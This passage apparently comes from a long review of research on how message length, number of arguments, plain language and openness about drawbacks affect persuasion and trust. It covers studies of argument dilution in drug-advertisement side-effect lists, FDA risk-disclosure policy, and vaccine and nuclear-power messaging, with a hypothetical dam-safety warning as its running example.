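Longer messages were more persuasive to students who knew little, and the quality of the arguments made no reliable difference to them. Students who knew a lot responded to quality and ignored length. Wood and colleagues had predicted this pattern, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. Each combination of conditions had only 8 to 14 people, and the test of whether length mattered more to the less knowledgeable students fell short of significance.

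Wood and colleagues also asked students to rate the message and the speaker, which comes close to measuring trust in the claim and trust in the source. Length had no effect on how strong, careful, convincing and fair students found the message, but they rated the speaker as slightly more expert and knowledgeable when he gave the long version. Oddly, this gain seems to have come mostly from the students who knew a lot, whose opinions did not change. Those who knew little rated the speaker equally expert either way, yet agreed with him more after the long version. The groups were small, so this pattern may be due to chance.

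Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave students two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable person. Among students who expected to discuss the topic at a later session, six arguments changed opinions more than two did. The number made no difference to the other students, although in Petty and Cacioppo's study uninvolved readers were the ones swayed by the number of arguments. Chaiken's uninvolved students may have relied on the speaker's likability instead because it was an easier cue.

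*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* reports a later attempt with three or nine arguments, in which some students could vote on their own final exam questions. The number of arguments had no significant effect, whether or not students could vote. But the arguments were of moderate quality, and six more of them give careful readers little reason to change their minds.

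People who live below a dam have a great deal at stake, so they will want to judge the company's reasons, but few of them can tell a good water-pressure reading from a bad one. They therefore fit neither of Petty and Cacioppo's groups. The theory predicts that people who are motivated but lack the ability to judge the reasons will rely on cues such as the source's reputation. The nearest match is the students in Wood's study who knew little, who were persuaded more by longer messages. But those students read a fellow student's opinion about environmental policy, and a company with a bad reputation might not get the same benefit from a longer explanation.

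### Looking like an expert and looking like a salesman

Bergman, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper*, argue that the number of arguments also affects how an audience sees the person making them. Someone who gives many reasons seems likely to know the subject well, but also to want very much to win.

Rinaldo's *How Every Extra Argument Raises Your Expertise and Their Guard*, a newsletter for people who give presentations, summarizes five experiments with more than 3,000 people. In one, 475 people read an email from an invented community member supporting a ballot measure. Half the emails gave one argument and half gave nine. People who read nine arguments thought the sender was more expert but also trying harder to persuade them. Their attitude to the measure was about the same as that of people who read one argument. The researchers found the same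 pattern with other subjects, including a new coffee brand and healthcare policy.

No difference in the final result can mean that the arguments did nothing, or that they did two things that cancelled out. To tell these apart, researchers split the effect into paths. Let $a_E$ be the amount by which the extra arguments raise perceived expertise, and $b_E$ the amount by which each point of perceived expertise raises support. Let $a_I$ and $b_I$ be the same quantities for perceived persuasive intent, where $b_I$ is negative because people resist someone who seems to be selling them something. Then

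$$\text{change in support} = a_E b_E + a_I b_I$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine arguments raise perceived expertise by 0.5 points and perceived intent by 0.8 points. If each point of expertise adds 0.4 to support and each point of intent subtracts 0.25, support gains 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and loses 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so it doesn't change.

The equation also shows how one side can win. The message stays the same, but an audience may care more about one impression than the other, which changes $b_E$ or $b_I$:

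| Audience | Through expertise | Through persuasive intent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular concern | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Cares more about expertise ($b_E$ = 0.6) | +0.30 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| Cares more about hidden motives ($b_I$ = −0.5) | +0.20 | −0.40 | −0.20 |

Bergman and colleagues found that nine arguments were more convincing than a shorter version when they told participants to listen to experts, but less convincing when they told participants to beware of people with an agenda.

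The experiments with instructions are better evidence for this explanation than the ballot experiment, because the instructions changed what readers cared about and the result changed too. In the ballot experiment, the researchers randomly assigned the number of arguments but could not randomly assign what readers thought of the sender. People who already liked the measure may have rated its supporter as more expert for that reason, which would make the expertise path look stronger than it is. However, the instructions told people to beware of agendas, and real audiences rarely get such a direct warning.

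The "about the same" result also has a margin of error. With 475 people split between two groups, a measured difference of zero is consistent with a true effect of up to about *d* = 0.18 in either direction, which is nearly a small effect by Cohen's benchmark. Nine arguments may therefore help or hurt slightly.

Catapano describes an earlier version of the research, in which three experiments tested whether the source seemed biased. This is slightly different from whether the source seemed to be trying to persuade. In one experiment, 369 people saw an Instagram post that gave either three or nine reasons to try a cold-brew coffee. The user seemed more expert but also more biased when the post gave nine reasons. People were no more interested in trying the coffee, although they rated the brand slightly higher. In another experiment, 969 people read between one and ten positive reviews of a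 restaurant, all by the same reviewer. The reviewer seemed both more expert and more biased with two reviews than with one.

Catapano's explanation is that people object when someone gives more arguments than the setting calls for. In the restaurant study, 84% of participants expected one review per person, and on average they thought 3.32 would be too many. It is strange for one person to write ten reviews of the same restaurant, whatever the reviews contain, so the study is weak evidence of how many reasons an organization can give in one document. Catapano expects the limit to be higher for an editorial or a proposal at a meeting. It is probably higher still for a safety report, since people expect those to be long.

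Whether the source has something to gain may matter more than the setting. Rinaldo also describes marketing experiments by Shu and Carlson (2014), in which people's impressions of a product improved with each added claim up to the third and then got worse. This happened only when the source had a reason to persuade, and further claims kept improving impressions when it had nothing to gain.

If the company gave nine reasons to believe that the dam is safe, the list would look like salesmanship, because the company saves money if people believe it. Nine reasons to leave town could be more persuasive, because that warning would cost the company money and embarrass it. Petty and Cacioppo note that people may accept a message because the speaker seems to be arguing against their own interests. An organization that is loosening its own rules is in the worst position, because every reason it gives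 for the change also serves its interests.

Extra arguments seem to make a source look more competent but more self-interested, whereas admitting uncertainty can make it look more honest but less competent. The long dam warning admits a lot of uncertainty but gives only one reason for the 2% figure, so Bergman's results are not evidence that readers would think the company was trying to sell them something.

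### Reasons that nobody asked for

Linguists at the University of Edinburgh have a different explanation for why extra reasons can backfire. In *The lady doth protest too much!*, Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues start from the idea that giving reasons takes effort, so people tend to do it only when they expect disagreement. Listeners know this, so when someone justifies an ordinary decision at length, they may infer that it has a problem they had not thought of.

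They put this into a mathematical model. A speaker chooses what to say, *u*, by how useful it is:

$$U(u) = \ln p(\text{listener accepts the action} \mid u) - \text{cost}(u)$$

Suppose a listener is 95% likely to accept a decision without any reasons and 99% likely to accept it with four. If the speaker's gain is the log of the ratio of these probabilities, giving the reasons gains him ln(0.99/0.95), or about 0.04. If the reasons would instead raise the listener's probability from 30% to 70%, the gain is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the effort of giving the reasons counts as 0.2 on the same scale, they are worth giving only in the second case. A listener who hears four reasons can infer from this that the speaker thought his probability of accepting was nearer 30% than 95%. He may then lower his own opinion of the decision, and the reasons have to offset that drop before they make him more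 likely to accept it.

Pulapura and colleagues tested the model on 60 people, who read text-message conversations between two characters. One character mentioned something she was doing and gave either four reasons or none. Participants rated how favourably she had expected her friend to view it, and how favourably the friend would view it now.

For everyday actions such as ordering a takeaway, the four reasons made participants think that she had expected a worse reaction, and did not improve the friend's final opinion. For weighty decisions such as moving to a new apartment, the reasons did improve the friend's final opinion, and participants did not infer that she had expected disapproval. Under the model, giving reasons can also leave the friend with a lower opinion than giving none, but this did not happen in either case.

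The experiment had a confound that matters for institutions. In the conversations about important decisions, the friend asked the speaker for an explanation, while in the everyday ones the speaker gave her reasons unprompted. The difference might come from the importance of the decision or from whether anyone had asked. When an organization announces a major change, usually the decision is important and people want to know the reasons. Residents would demand reasons if the dam company said it was emptying the reservoir, but if it gave four reasons for a routine inspection, some of them would suspect it had found a problem.

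Pulapura and colleagues compared only giving four reasons with giving none, and they suspect that the best number for an everyday action is between the two. Their participants also guessed how a character would feel, which may differ from how they would react themselves.

### Longer answers to quiz questions

Quiz questions have correct answers, so researchers can use them to check whether people believe an explanation too readily, which they can't do in persuasion experiments about ballot measures or graduation exams. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people questions with an AI model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them even more confident, although the answers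 were no more likely to be correct.

This is the clearest case of length raising trust in a claim without good reason. It also fits the rule that length implies strength, since people who cannot answer a question themselves have trouble judging the explanation. Steyvers and colleagues then changed the explanations so that their wording reflected the model's confidence in each answer. People's estimates came closer to the truth, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hedges that varied with the reliability of the answer therefore helped readers, an effect that cannot be shown by testing a single hedge on a single number.

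The models in the study were far weaker than today's, so people may no longer overestimate AI accuracy on such questions by as much. The effect of length on readers is less likely to have changed, but it is harder to say how far it extends to institutions. Participants had little to lose from a wrong quiz answer and no reason to suspect an ulterior motive. People who suspect a dam company of hiding a problem might take a long explanation as further evidence that it is. The study applies best as a warning to the company that, if a longer text makes residents more confident in the 2% figure, this doesn't show that they have understood the evidence for it.

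### What short and simple texts gain

Communicators are often told to keep to a few points, particularly when correcting a false belief. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues tested this advice. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *What effect does the number of counterarguments have on reducing misperceptions*, four to six counterarguments reduced belief in a doubtful claim at least as much as a smaller number did, as long as they were relevant. This test is closer to a risk warning than the studies of coffee and restaurants are, because participants judged whether a factual claim was true. The effect of adding arguments varies even among products. *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm‐Generated Content Effectiveness* (2025) found that listing more features in a company's posts tended to help practical products more than ones people buy for pleasure.

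The case for simplicity is stronger than the case for brevity. *From Complexity to Clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) compared the lay summaries that scientists write for the journal *PNAS* with summaries of the same papers by the AI model GPT-4. The scientists' summaries were only a little simpler than their technical abstracts, while GPT-4's were much simpler. People who read the simpler versions understood the research better and described it in more detail in their own words. They rated the scientists as more credible and trustworthy, but less intelligent.

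Here, as in some of the experiments on hedging, some parts of trust in the source rose while others fell. The trade-off looks good for most organizations, but Markowitz's readers were judging unfamiliar scientists whose research did not threaten them. People deciding whether to leave their homes might care more about whether the engineers are clever.

Markowitz changed the difficulty of the wording, which is separate from the amount of information. The long dam warning uses mostly short, common words, so it would be easier to read than a 20-word warning full of engineering terms. An organization can therefore get the benefit of plain language without leaving out its caveats.

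Plain language can make readers too confident in their own judgment, which the German psychologist Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues call the easiness effect. In *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (2017), they gave laypeople either popular science articles or articles on the same subjects written for experts. Readers of the popular articles agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their own judgment of them. Their earlier study, *The Seduction of Easiness* (2012), found that easy texts also made laypeople more willing to rely on their own evaluation and less inclined to defer to an expert. The readers were no better qualified to judge the claims, but they mistook being able to follow a text for being able to tell whether it was true.

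Scharrer's readers trusted the claim more and felt less need for the experts behind it. Judged by trust in the claim alone, this is a success, but it may be a problem for a risk warning. The flat dam warning is the easiest of the four to read. If the easiness effect applies to it, some residents will readily accept the 2% and decide for themselves whether their parents should stay in the house by the river, without thinking to ask an engineer about the eastern end.

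## Long side-effect lists in drug advertisements

Drug advertisements raise a different worry, that a long warning can lose force because it leaves nothing out. Only the United States and New Zealand let companies advertise prescription drugs to the public. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to disclose risks as well as benefits, so American television ads typically include a long list of side effects, from stroke and suicidal thoughts to headache and dry mouth. Every item is true, and a patient might want to know about any of them.

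Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements*, tested how including minor side effects changes the effect of a drug warning, in six experiments with 3,059 Americans. In the first, 804 people listened to a real commercial for Cymbalta, a depression drug. Half heard the full 78 seconds, and half heard a 75-second version from which the researchers had cut nausea, dry mouth and constipation. Everyone then rated how serious and how harmful the side effects were, from 1 to 7. People who heard the complete list rated them as less severe.

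The same thing happened with other drugs and formats. The table leaves out the sixth experiment, which is in the paper's supplement.

| Drug and format | People | Severity, full list | Severity, major effects only | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta (depression), audio commercial | 804 | 5.43 | 5.62 | 0.17 |
| Lunesta (insomnia), print ad | 400 | 4.09 | 4.41 | 0.25 |
| Abilify (depression), one-page fact box | 399 | 5.33 | 5.74 | 0.37 |
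| Concerta (attention deficit disorder), ad text | 452 | 5.13 | 5.47 | 0.30 |
| Xylopinol (invented insomnia drug), short text | 400 | 5.52 | 5.85 | 0.33 |

Across all six experiments, the pooled effect was *d* = 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.37). If we randomly picked one person who saw only the major side effects and one who saw the full list, the first would give the higher severity rating about 58% of the time. The effect is small, but in the Cymbalta test the researchers produced it by cutting less than 4% of the commercial.

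Forgetting the serious items cannot explain why people who heard the full list were less alarmed. When Sivanathan and Kakkar asked the Cymbalta listeners to name the major side effects, those who had heard the full list remembered more of them than those who had heard the short version (3.18 on average, against 2.78). Each extra major effect remembered went with a severity rating about half a point higher among people who heard the short version, but with almost no difference among those who heard the full one. In a separate test, ratings were about the same whether the minor effects came before or after the major ones.

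### Averaging instead of adding

This is the dilution effect, which Weaver and colleagues found in lists of reasons to vote. Psychologists first described it in judgments where irrelevant facts weakened the influence of relevant ones, such as whether a suspect was guilty. Sivanathan and Kakkar extended it to facts that are relevant but weak, such as dry mouth, which is a real but minor drawback of a drug.

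The usual explanation is that people average the items in a list when they should add them up. Suppose a reader scores two grave side effects at 9 and 8 for severity, and then reads about a trivial one that scores 2:

| | Two grave effects | With the trivial one |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (9 + 8) / 2 = 8.5 | (9 + 8 + 2) / 3 ≈ 6.3 |
| Sum | 9 + 8 = 17 | 9 + 8 + 2 = 19 |

For someone deciding whether to take the drug, the total severity of its side effects is a better guide than the average. Liver damage and a dry mouth together are slightly worse than liver damage alone, so the longer list should never make the drug look safer.

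Averaging the side effects gives the right answer to "How serious are the drug's side effects?" if the question means "How serious is a typical one?", but not to questions about the drug as a whole. In four of the experiments, people also rated the overall risk of using the drug, and those who saw the full list rated it 0.3 to 0.4 points lower each time. In the Concerta experiment, they also thought the drug safer to take.

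People do not average all the items equally, though. The four major effects of Xylopinol were memory loss, depression, severe liver issues and suicidal thoughts, and together they earned a rating of 5.85. If headache and dry mouth would each rate 2 on their own (an invented figure), a plain average of all six would be (4 × 5.85 + 2 × 2) / 6, or about 4.6. The actual rating was 5.52. To reproduce it, each minor effect has to count about a fifth as much as a major one:

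$$\frac{4 \times 5.85 + 2 \times 0.19 \times 2}{4 + 2 \times 0.19} \approx 5.52$$

So readers seem to know that a headache matters less than liver damage, but they still let it pull their judgment down.

If the problem comes from the weight people give to each side effect, changing those weights should fix it. Sivanathan and Kakkar showed another 204 people the full Xylopinol list with the major effects in large, bold red type and the minor ones in ordinary black. These people rated the severity at 5.84, almost the same as people who saw only the major effects. In this experiment, formatting removed the conflict between a complete warning and a strong one. However, the participants read a few plain sentences about an invented drug, with no actors or claims of benefit to distract them. The formatting also can't be used when an announcer reads the list aloud.

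The dam company could have the same problem if it listed the effects of a failure. "The flood would destroy the houses on the river road, cut off the hospital and close the boating lake" may sound milder than the same sentence without the lake. The company could put the lake in a separate paragraph about minor disruption. The dilution effect is no reason to cut the sentence about the broken instruments at the eastern end, because a gap in the safety readings is not trivial.

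### Appeal and price

Sivanathan and Kakkar also conclude that longer lists make drugs more attractive, and that the FDA's rules have therefore made drugs easier to sell. The evidence for this is weaker. Participants said how likely they would be to buy the drug, how effective they thought it was, and what it should cost relative to the average price of its competitors, from 50% below to 50% above. The researchers combined the three answers into one score and did not report willingness to pay separately.

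For Cymbalta, Lunesta and Xylopinol, people who saw the full list did not find the drug significantly more appealing than people who saw the short one. Sivanathan and Kakkar report no such direct comparison for Abilify and Concerta. In all five experiments, they found an indirect effect, in which the full list made the side effects seem less severe, and people who thought them less severe liked the drug more. The effect was small, between 0.06 and 0.14 on the combined score. Bergman and colleagues used the same kind of indirect path for expertise and persuasive intent.

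The full list may also have put people off in some other way that cancelled the gain. Or the path may partly reflect what people already liked, as in Bergman's ballot experiment. Either way, the experiments show that listing minor side effects makes a drug seem less dangerous, but not that it makes people want the drug more.

### Short lists that say they are short

FDA researchers worked with the research institute RTI International to test shorter risk lists. Betts, Boudewyns and colleagues (2018), in *Serious and actionable risks, plus disclosure*, recruited 1,500 adults who said they had depression, insomnia or high cholesterol, and showed them a television ad for a drug for their condition. Some saw the original ad, and others saw a version that mentioned only risks that were serious or that a patient could act on. Each version came with or without a statement that the ad did not cover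 every risk.

Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials Study Alternative Approach to Presenting Risk Info*, gives the number of risks in each ad, and Public Citizen's *Comments on Knowledge Ecology International's August 3, 2020, Citizen Petition* (2020) reprints the memory results. People "recalled" a serious risk if they named it unprompted and "recognized" it if they picked it out when shown it.

| Group and drug | Risks in ad, full → short | Serious risks recalled | Serious risks recognized |
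|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, Abilify | 17 → 8 | 12% → 16% | 68% → 73% |
| Insomnia, Lunesta | 11 → 6 | 20% → 24% | 70% → 75% |
| High cholesterol, Crestor | 6 → 4 | 28% → 33% | 72% → 73% |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. The short version also helped people with depression or insomnia recognize more of the drug's benefits. Saying that other risks existed did not interfere with what people remembered, and 63% to 70% recognized the statement afterwards.

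The results for perceived danger were less consistent. The short list made the side effects seem more severe only in the depression group, where it left out nine risks. Sivanathan and Kakkar had found dilution with both Abilify and Lunesta, but Betts and colleagues found it only with Abilify.

Even the Abilify result has another possible cause. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes all broadcast advertising of prescription drugs, points out that the short Abilify list began by warning of "severe, life-threatening reactions", while the full lists began with something like "Crestor is not right for everyone". People may have reacted to the opening words rather than to the missing items. Public Citizen also objects that no difference in memory exceeded five percentage points. Abilify's short list contained eight risks, so recall of 12% after the full ad and 16% after the short one means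 that people remembered, on average, about one of them and about 1.3 of them, respectively.

The two teams also found opposite effects on memory. The longer Cymbalta commercial improved recall of the major side effects, while the longer television ads reduced it. Sivanathan and Kakkar cut only three items, and they told people beforehand to listen for side effects. People given that instruction can probably cope with a longer list than people watching an ordinary ad.

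Long risk lists may also cause fewer problems in print than on television, because readers set their own pace. FDA's *Completed Research Projects*, a catalogue of the agency's advertising studies, describes a 2022 experiment in which people spent more time on print ads with a long safety section or a separate summary page, and sometimes remembered more risks. Including both gave no additional benefit.

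Viewers are sometimes right to worry less about a drug's risks. In a project the FDA completed in 2019, television ads that gave figures for several categories of risk helped people understand the risks better and made the drug seem less risky. A figure can show viewers that a frightening side effect is rare, which is a good reason to worry less, but a headache at the end of the list gives them no such reason. Another FDA project found that the spoken lists in television ads often named many risks without figures for how common or severe they were, so viewers had little besides the list itself to judge the risks by.

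### Where the US rules are heading

US rules treat print and broadcast advertising differently, as Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026) explains. A print ad must summarize all the side effects and the conditions that rule out taking the drug. A television or radio ad must give the major risks, but can leave out the full summary if it directs people to the complete information elsewhere, such as a website, a phone number or a doctor. The FDA calls this "adequate provision". The agency's 1997 guidance on how to provide it made television advertising practical, because few companies could afford the airtime to read out a full summary.

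In August 2017, a few weeks after Betts and colleagues published their results online, the FDA was considering even shorter broadcast lists. According to RAPS (2017), a professional society for regulatory specialists, companies would have named only severe, serious or actionable risks and added a notice such as "This is not a full list of risks and side effects." The agency's next major rule, issued in November 2023, left out that plan and set five standards for presenting the major risks in a "clear, conspicuous and neutral manner" (RAPS, *FDA cracks down on drug ads, promises to end adequate provision 'loophole'*, 2025).

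Since then, policy has moved towards longer lists. In September 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to increase the amount of risk information in drug advertising. HHS called adequate provision a "loophole" that let companies withhold vital safety information, and announced that the FDA would abolish it. The FDA's regulatory agenda scheduled the proposed rule for December 2026, and Latham & Watkins expect 60 to 90 days of public comment after publication, so the current rules will still apply at the start of 2027.

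If the change goes through, a television ad would have to include the full summary, which runs to several pages for many drugs. Latham & Watkins thinks this could amount to a ban on broadcast advertising. Experts whom Eglovitch (2026) interviewed for *Experts* agreed, and added that many consumers could find such ads hard to understand.

HHS argues mainly that the ads lead to unnecessary prescriptions and mislead patients. It cites no experiment in which people judged a drug's risks better after hearing a longer list. If companies broadcast full summaries, Sivanathan and Kakkar's results suggest that viewers would think the drugs are less dangerous than they do now. If companies stopped advertising on television, the rule might still achieve what HHS wants without informing viewers.

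### Perceived risk is not trust

Sivanathan and Kakkar did not ask whether people trusted the drug company, the advertisement or the FDA. Betts and colleagues concentrated on memory and on perceived risks and benefits. Neither team's results therefore show whether a long list reduces trust in the source. They also do not show a loss of trust in the claim, because someone can believe every item on the Xylopinol list and still think the drug is fairly mild.

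Trust could even move the other way. A company that discloses minor side effects such as dry mouth may seem thorough. If an ad mentions only the worst risks, a patient who then gets a headache may suspect the company of hiding the others. In a national survey that the FDA analysed, 52% of respondents said that drug ads gave too little information about risks. A notice that the list is incomplete might protect a company from that suspicion, but roughly a third of viewers in the FDA's experiment did not recognize the notice afterwards. Those viewers would have had no reason to look for the missing risks and might feel misled if a pharmacist mentioned them.

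## Vaccine messages that state the drawbacks

The drug-advertising experiments did not measure trust. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers measured it alongside willingness to be vaccinated because health authorities needed both. The authorities wanted people to accept new vaccines quickly but also had to disclose side effects, a few of which could be fatal. *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, a press release from Aarhus University, mentions very rare blood clots after the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines and reports of heart inflammation after the Pfizer-BioNTech one. In it, Michael Bang Petersen, a political scientist at the university, says politicians have an incentive to play down such problems so that more people get vaccinated.

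### Bad news lowers acceptance and raises trust

Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, tested the effects of playing down a vaccine's drawbacks. They ran preregistered experiments on representative samples of more than 13,000 people, half American and half Danish. Some participants read vague messages about a vaccine, while others read transparent messages that disclosed either its positive or its negative features. The researchers compared the groups' acceptance of the vaccine, trust in health authorities and belief in conspiracy theories.

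Transparent messages about the vaccine's negative features made people less willing to accept it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague, reassuring messages did not increase acceptance, and they lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. The press release makes the slightly stronger claim that vagueness reduced acceptance. It also says that transparent messages increased support when their facts were neutral or positive.

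An authority can choose how openly it describes a vaccine, but it can't choose the vaccine's side effects. If the facts are favorable, openness increases both acceptance and trust. If they are unfavorable, openness reduces acceptance somewhat, though accuracy still makes the source more credible. This tradeoff between trust in the source and immediate compliance is the clearest in any of the experiments so far.

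Petersen describes the hesitancy that follows bad news as "reason-based". A doctor can answer a specific worry about blood clots by explaining how rare they are, but people who hesitate because the authorities seem to be hiding something have a reason to discount the doctor's answer too. The results for trust and conspiracy beliefs fit this argument. But the argument also requires that a later explanation wins hesitant people back, which an experiment with a single message cannot show.

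### A leaflet that persuades and a leaflet that informs

John Kerr, who also led the twelve-country study of COVID-19 figures, and colleagues at Cambridge compared persuasive official texts with versions rewritten to follow five rules, which Blastland and colleagues had published in *Nature* in 2020. The comparison appears in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022). Under these rules, communicators should inform people rather than persuade them, give both benefits and risks in proportion to the evidence, disclose uncertainties, state how good the evidence is, and correct likely misunderstandings in advance. Three of the paper's five authors had helped write the rules they were testing, although the team registered its main measures beforehand.

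The first trial took place in April 2021, before most British people under 50 could get a vaccine. It included 2,928 unvaccinated adults. One group read a persuasive message adapted from the website of the National Health Service (NHS), which encouraged vaccination and called the vaccines "safe and effective". It listed minor side effects without giving their frequency. Another group read a balanced message that presented vaccination as the reader's own choice. This version gave the size of a typical clinical trial, the number of COVID-19 cases among people who did and did not get the vaccine, and how often common side effects occurred. It said that effectiveness varied between vaccines and that nobody knew how long immunity would last. It also explained why regulators had worked so fast, and said that the vaccines do not alter DNA or affect fertility. (A third group read a lightly edited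 version of the NHS text, and Kerr and colleagues report its results separately.)

In the second trial, 1,034 participants read about a proposed new nuclear power station in Britain. The persuasive message came from government policy documents and listed reliable low-carbon energy, 10,000 jobs and falling construction costs as benefits. The balanced message added that nuclear power costs more per unit than renewable energy and that operating the plant safely and storing its waste are difficult. It also gave ranges for the costs and described the evidence for the job figures as low-quality.

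Participants rated trust in the claim and in the source from 1 to 7:

| | Persuasive | Balanced | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines: trust in the claim | 5.28 | 5.39 | 0.08 |
| Vaccines: trust in the source | 5.16 | 5.28 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear power: trust in the claim | 4.70 | 4.92 | 0.17 |
| Nuclear power: trust in the source | 4.35 | 4.63 | 0.20 |

The balanced message did slightly better every time, but only the nuclear differences were statistically significant. For vaccines, the data on trust in the claim were about five times as likely if the two messages worked equally well as if they did not.

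In these trials, Kerr and colleagues did not tell participants who had written the messages, and asked only how trustworthy the people responsible for them seemed. A reader who knows that a text comes from the NHS, or from a government they voted against, already has an opinion of the source, and two pages of text may do less to change it.

### Who trusted the balanced version more

The averages conceal a difference between sceptics and supporters. Before the first trial, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "The currently available COVID-19 vaccines are safe", and their average score was 5.28 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 1.34. Kerr and colleagues then fitted a line showing how the effect of the balanced message on trust in the claim depended on that score:

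$$\text{gain in trust} = 0.05 - 0.13z, \qquad z = \frac{\text{score} - 5.28}{1.34}$$

The gain is in standard deviations of the trust ratings, so it reads much like *d*. A person at the neutral midpoint, with a score of 4, has *z* = −0.96, and the gain is 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17. For a person at 7, *z* is 1.28 and the result is a loss of 0.12. The same calculation for trust in the source and for the nuclear trial gives these estimates:

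| Opinion before reading | Vaccines: claim | Vaccines: source | Nuclear: claim | Nuclear: source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As unfavourable as possible | +0.46 | +0.54 | +0.72 | +0.67 |
| Neutral | +0.17 | +0.20 | +0.28 | +0.30 |
| As favourable as possible | −0.12 | −0.13 | −0.17 | −0.07 |

The vaccine figures are least certain in the top row, because few participants were that hostile and the figures assume a straight-line trend. The losses in the bottom row are small, and the nuclear ones may be due to chance. In the vaccine trial, though, the strongest supporters, about 14% of the sample, trusted the persuasive message slightly more.

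This could explain why the average gain was significant only for nuclear power. Most people in the vaccine trial already thought the vaccines were safe and effective, whereas opinion about nuclear power was more evenly split, so the balanced message could raise trust among more people in that trial. That message is also more useful to an organization than the averages suggest, because the people who trusted it more were the ones who had doubts. Residents who already believe the dam company would probably trust any version of its warning about equally.

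Kerr and colleagues also looked for reactance, the irritation people have at feeling pushed towards a choice. On average, the two versions caused about the same amount of anger and mental arguing. Sceptics argued less with the balanced version in both trials and were also less angry in the vaccine trial.

### Intentions and knowledge

The two vaccine messages produced no significant difference in people's intention to get vaccinated, even among sceptics, who had shown extra trust. An organization that is open about drawbacks in order to raise uptake may therefore be disappointed.

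The result also does not rule out that openness reduces uptake. With about 980 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference is about ±0.09 standard deviations. If 80% of people would otherwise accept a vaccine, a shift of that size would change acceptance by two or three percentage points, enough to matter to a health ministry.

In the nuclear trial, people who read the persuasive message supported the new power station significantly more than people who read the balanced one, even though they trusted their message less. Kerr and colleagues did not ask about support beforehand, so they cannot tell whether the persuasive message raised support, the balanced message lowered it, or both.

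Compliance may depend mainly on what the drawbacks are, which would explain the difference between the topics. The vaccine evidence was favourable, and both vaccine messages said that serious side effects such as blood clots were extremely rare, so the balanced version contained little new bad news. The nuclear version told readers that other clean energy was cheaper, which is a good reason to support the plant less. Petersen's participants also became less willing to take a vaccine when they read about its negative features. No one has tested this explanation directly, and the trials differed in other ways, including that the nuclear trial concerned a national policy and not the reader's own body.

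It is harder to tell whether people made better decisions. Kerr and colleagues found that readers of the two versions rated their understanding of the text about the same. But self-reported understanding is a poor substitute for a test of what people know, as the easiness effect suggests.

### A bundle of changes

The balanced messages differed from the persuasive ones in their purpose, drawbacks, ranges, account of the evidence and corrections of myths. The trials can show the combined effect of these changes, but not which of them helped. Some may even have reduced trust. Kerr and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which readers trusted a message less when it described its evidence as low in quality. The balanced nuclear text described the evidence for its job figures that way and was still trusted more overall, so the admission may have lowered trust while the rest of the text raised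 it by more. An organization that adds one caveat to an otherwise promotional leaflet cannot count on the same result.

In the vaccine trial, the balanced message was also longer than the persuasive one (542 words against 289), and readers said it took slightly more effort to read. Its length may have reduced trust and its openness restored it, or neither may have mattered. Kerr and colleagues made the nuclear messages almost equal in length, at 313 words for the balanced version and 322 for the persuasive one. Extra length therefore cannot explain the gain in trust there, but that trial also cannot show how length affects trust.

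The persuasive messages were also fairly mild. They came from real official texts, and Kerr and colleagues point out that a message designed to be as persuasive as possible would have left out the risks altogether. All the messages promoted either vaccines or nuclear power, so the trials give no evidence about warnings that exaggerate a danger.

Stating uncertainty that does not exist can also reduce both trust and compliance. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) text on vaccines and autism reflected the scientific consensus that there is no link until 2025, when the agency changed it to stress uncertainty. The University of Copenhagen (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read different versions of the text. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports that people who read the new version thought vaccines riskier, were less inclined to get them and trusted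 the CDC less, whatever their politics. The second of the five rules excludes messages like this, which express more doubt than the evidence supports.

### Judging a message by uptake or by the decision

Two officials could read all these results and disagree about which leaflet to print, because one wants as many people as possible to get vaccinated and the other wants people to understand the choice, even if fewer then get vaccinated.

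The first official has a serious case, because refusing a vaccine may harm others who had no say in the decision, and delay during an epidemic causes deaths. By this standard, the persuasive nuclear message did better than the balanced one, and Petersen's transparent message about drawbacks failed.

Many people who argue for transparency also use this standard. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* (2021) notes that many commentators wanted authorities to publish trial results because they expected this to improve uptake, while others wanted to protect public trust or thought disclosure was an ethical duty. Marc Chadeau-Hyam, a researcher on the study described in Gavi's *Major study suggests transparent communication is key to vaccine uptake*, says that "making communication transparent and informative" is the thing most worth investing in for future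 pandemics. His study found that some groups who were hesitant at first were less likely to remain unvaccinated, which is a reason to keep informing them. But defending openness by its effect on uptake is risky, because the defence fails when an experiment such as Petersen's finds that uptake fell.

Careful wording can narrow the gap while still disclosing the risk. *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* reports a trial with 8,998 people in the United States and Britain. Adding the label "very low risk" to the numerical rate of side effects raised willingness to get vaccinated by 3.0 percentage points, and comparing the risk with deaths in motor vehicles raised it by 2.4. The second official might prefer the comparison because it gives readers something to measure the number against, while the label gives them the writer's opinion.

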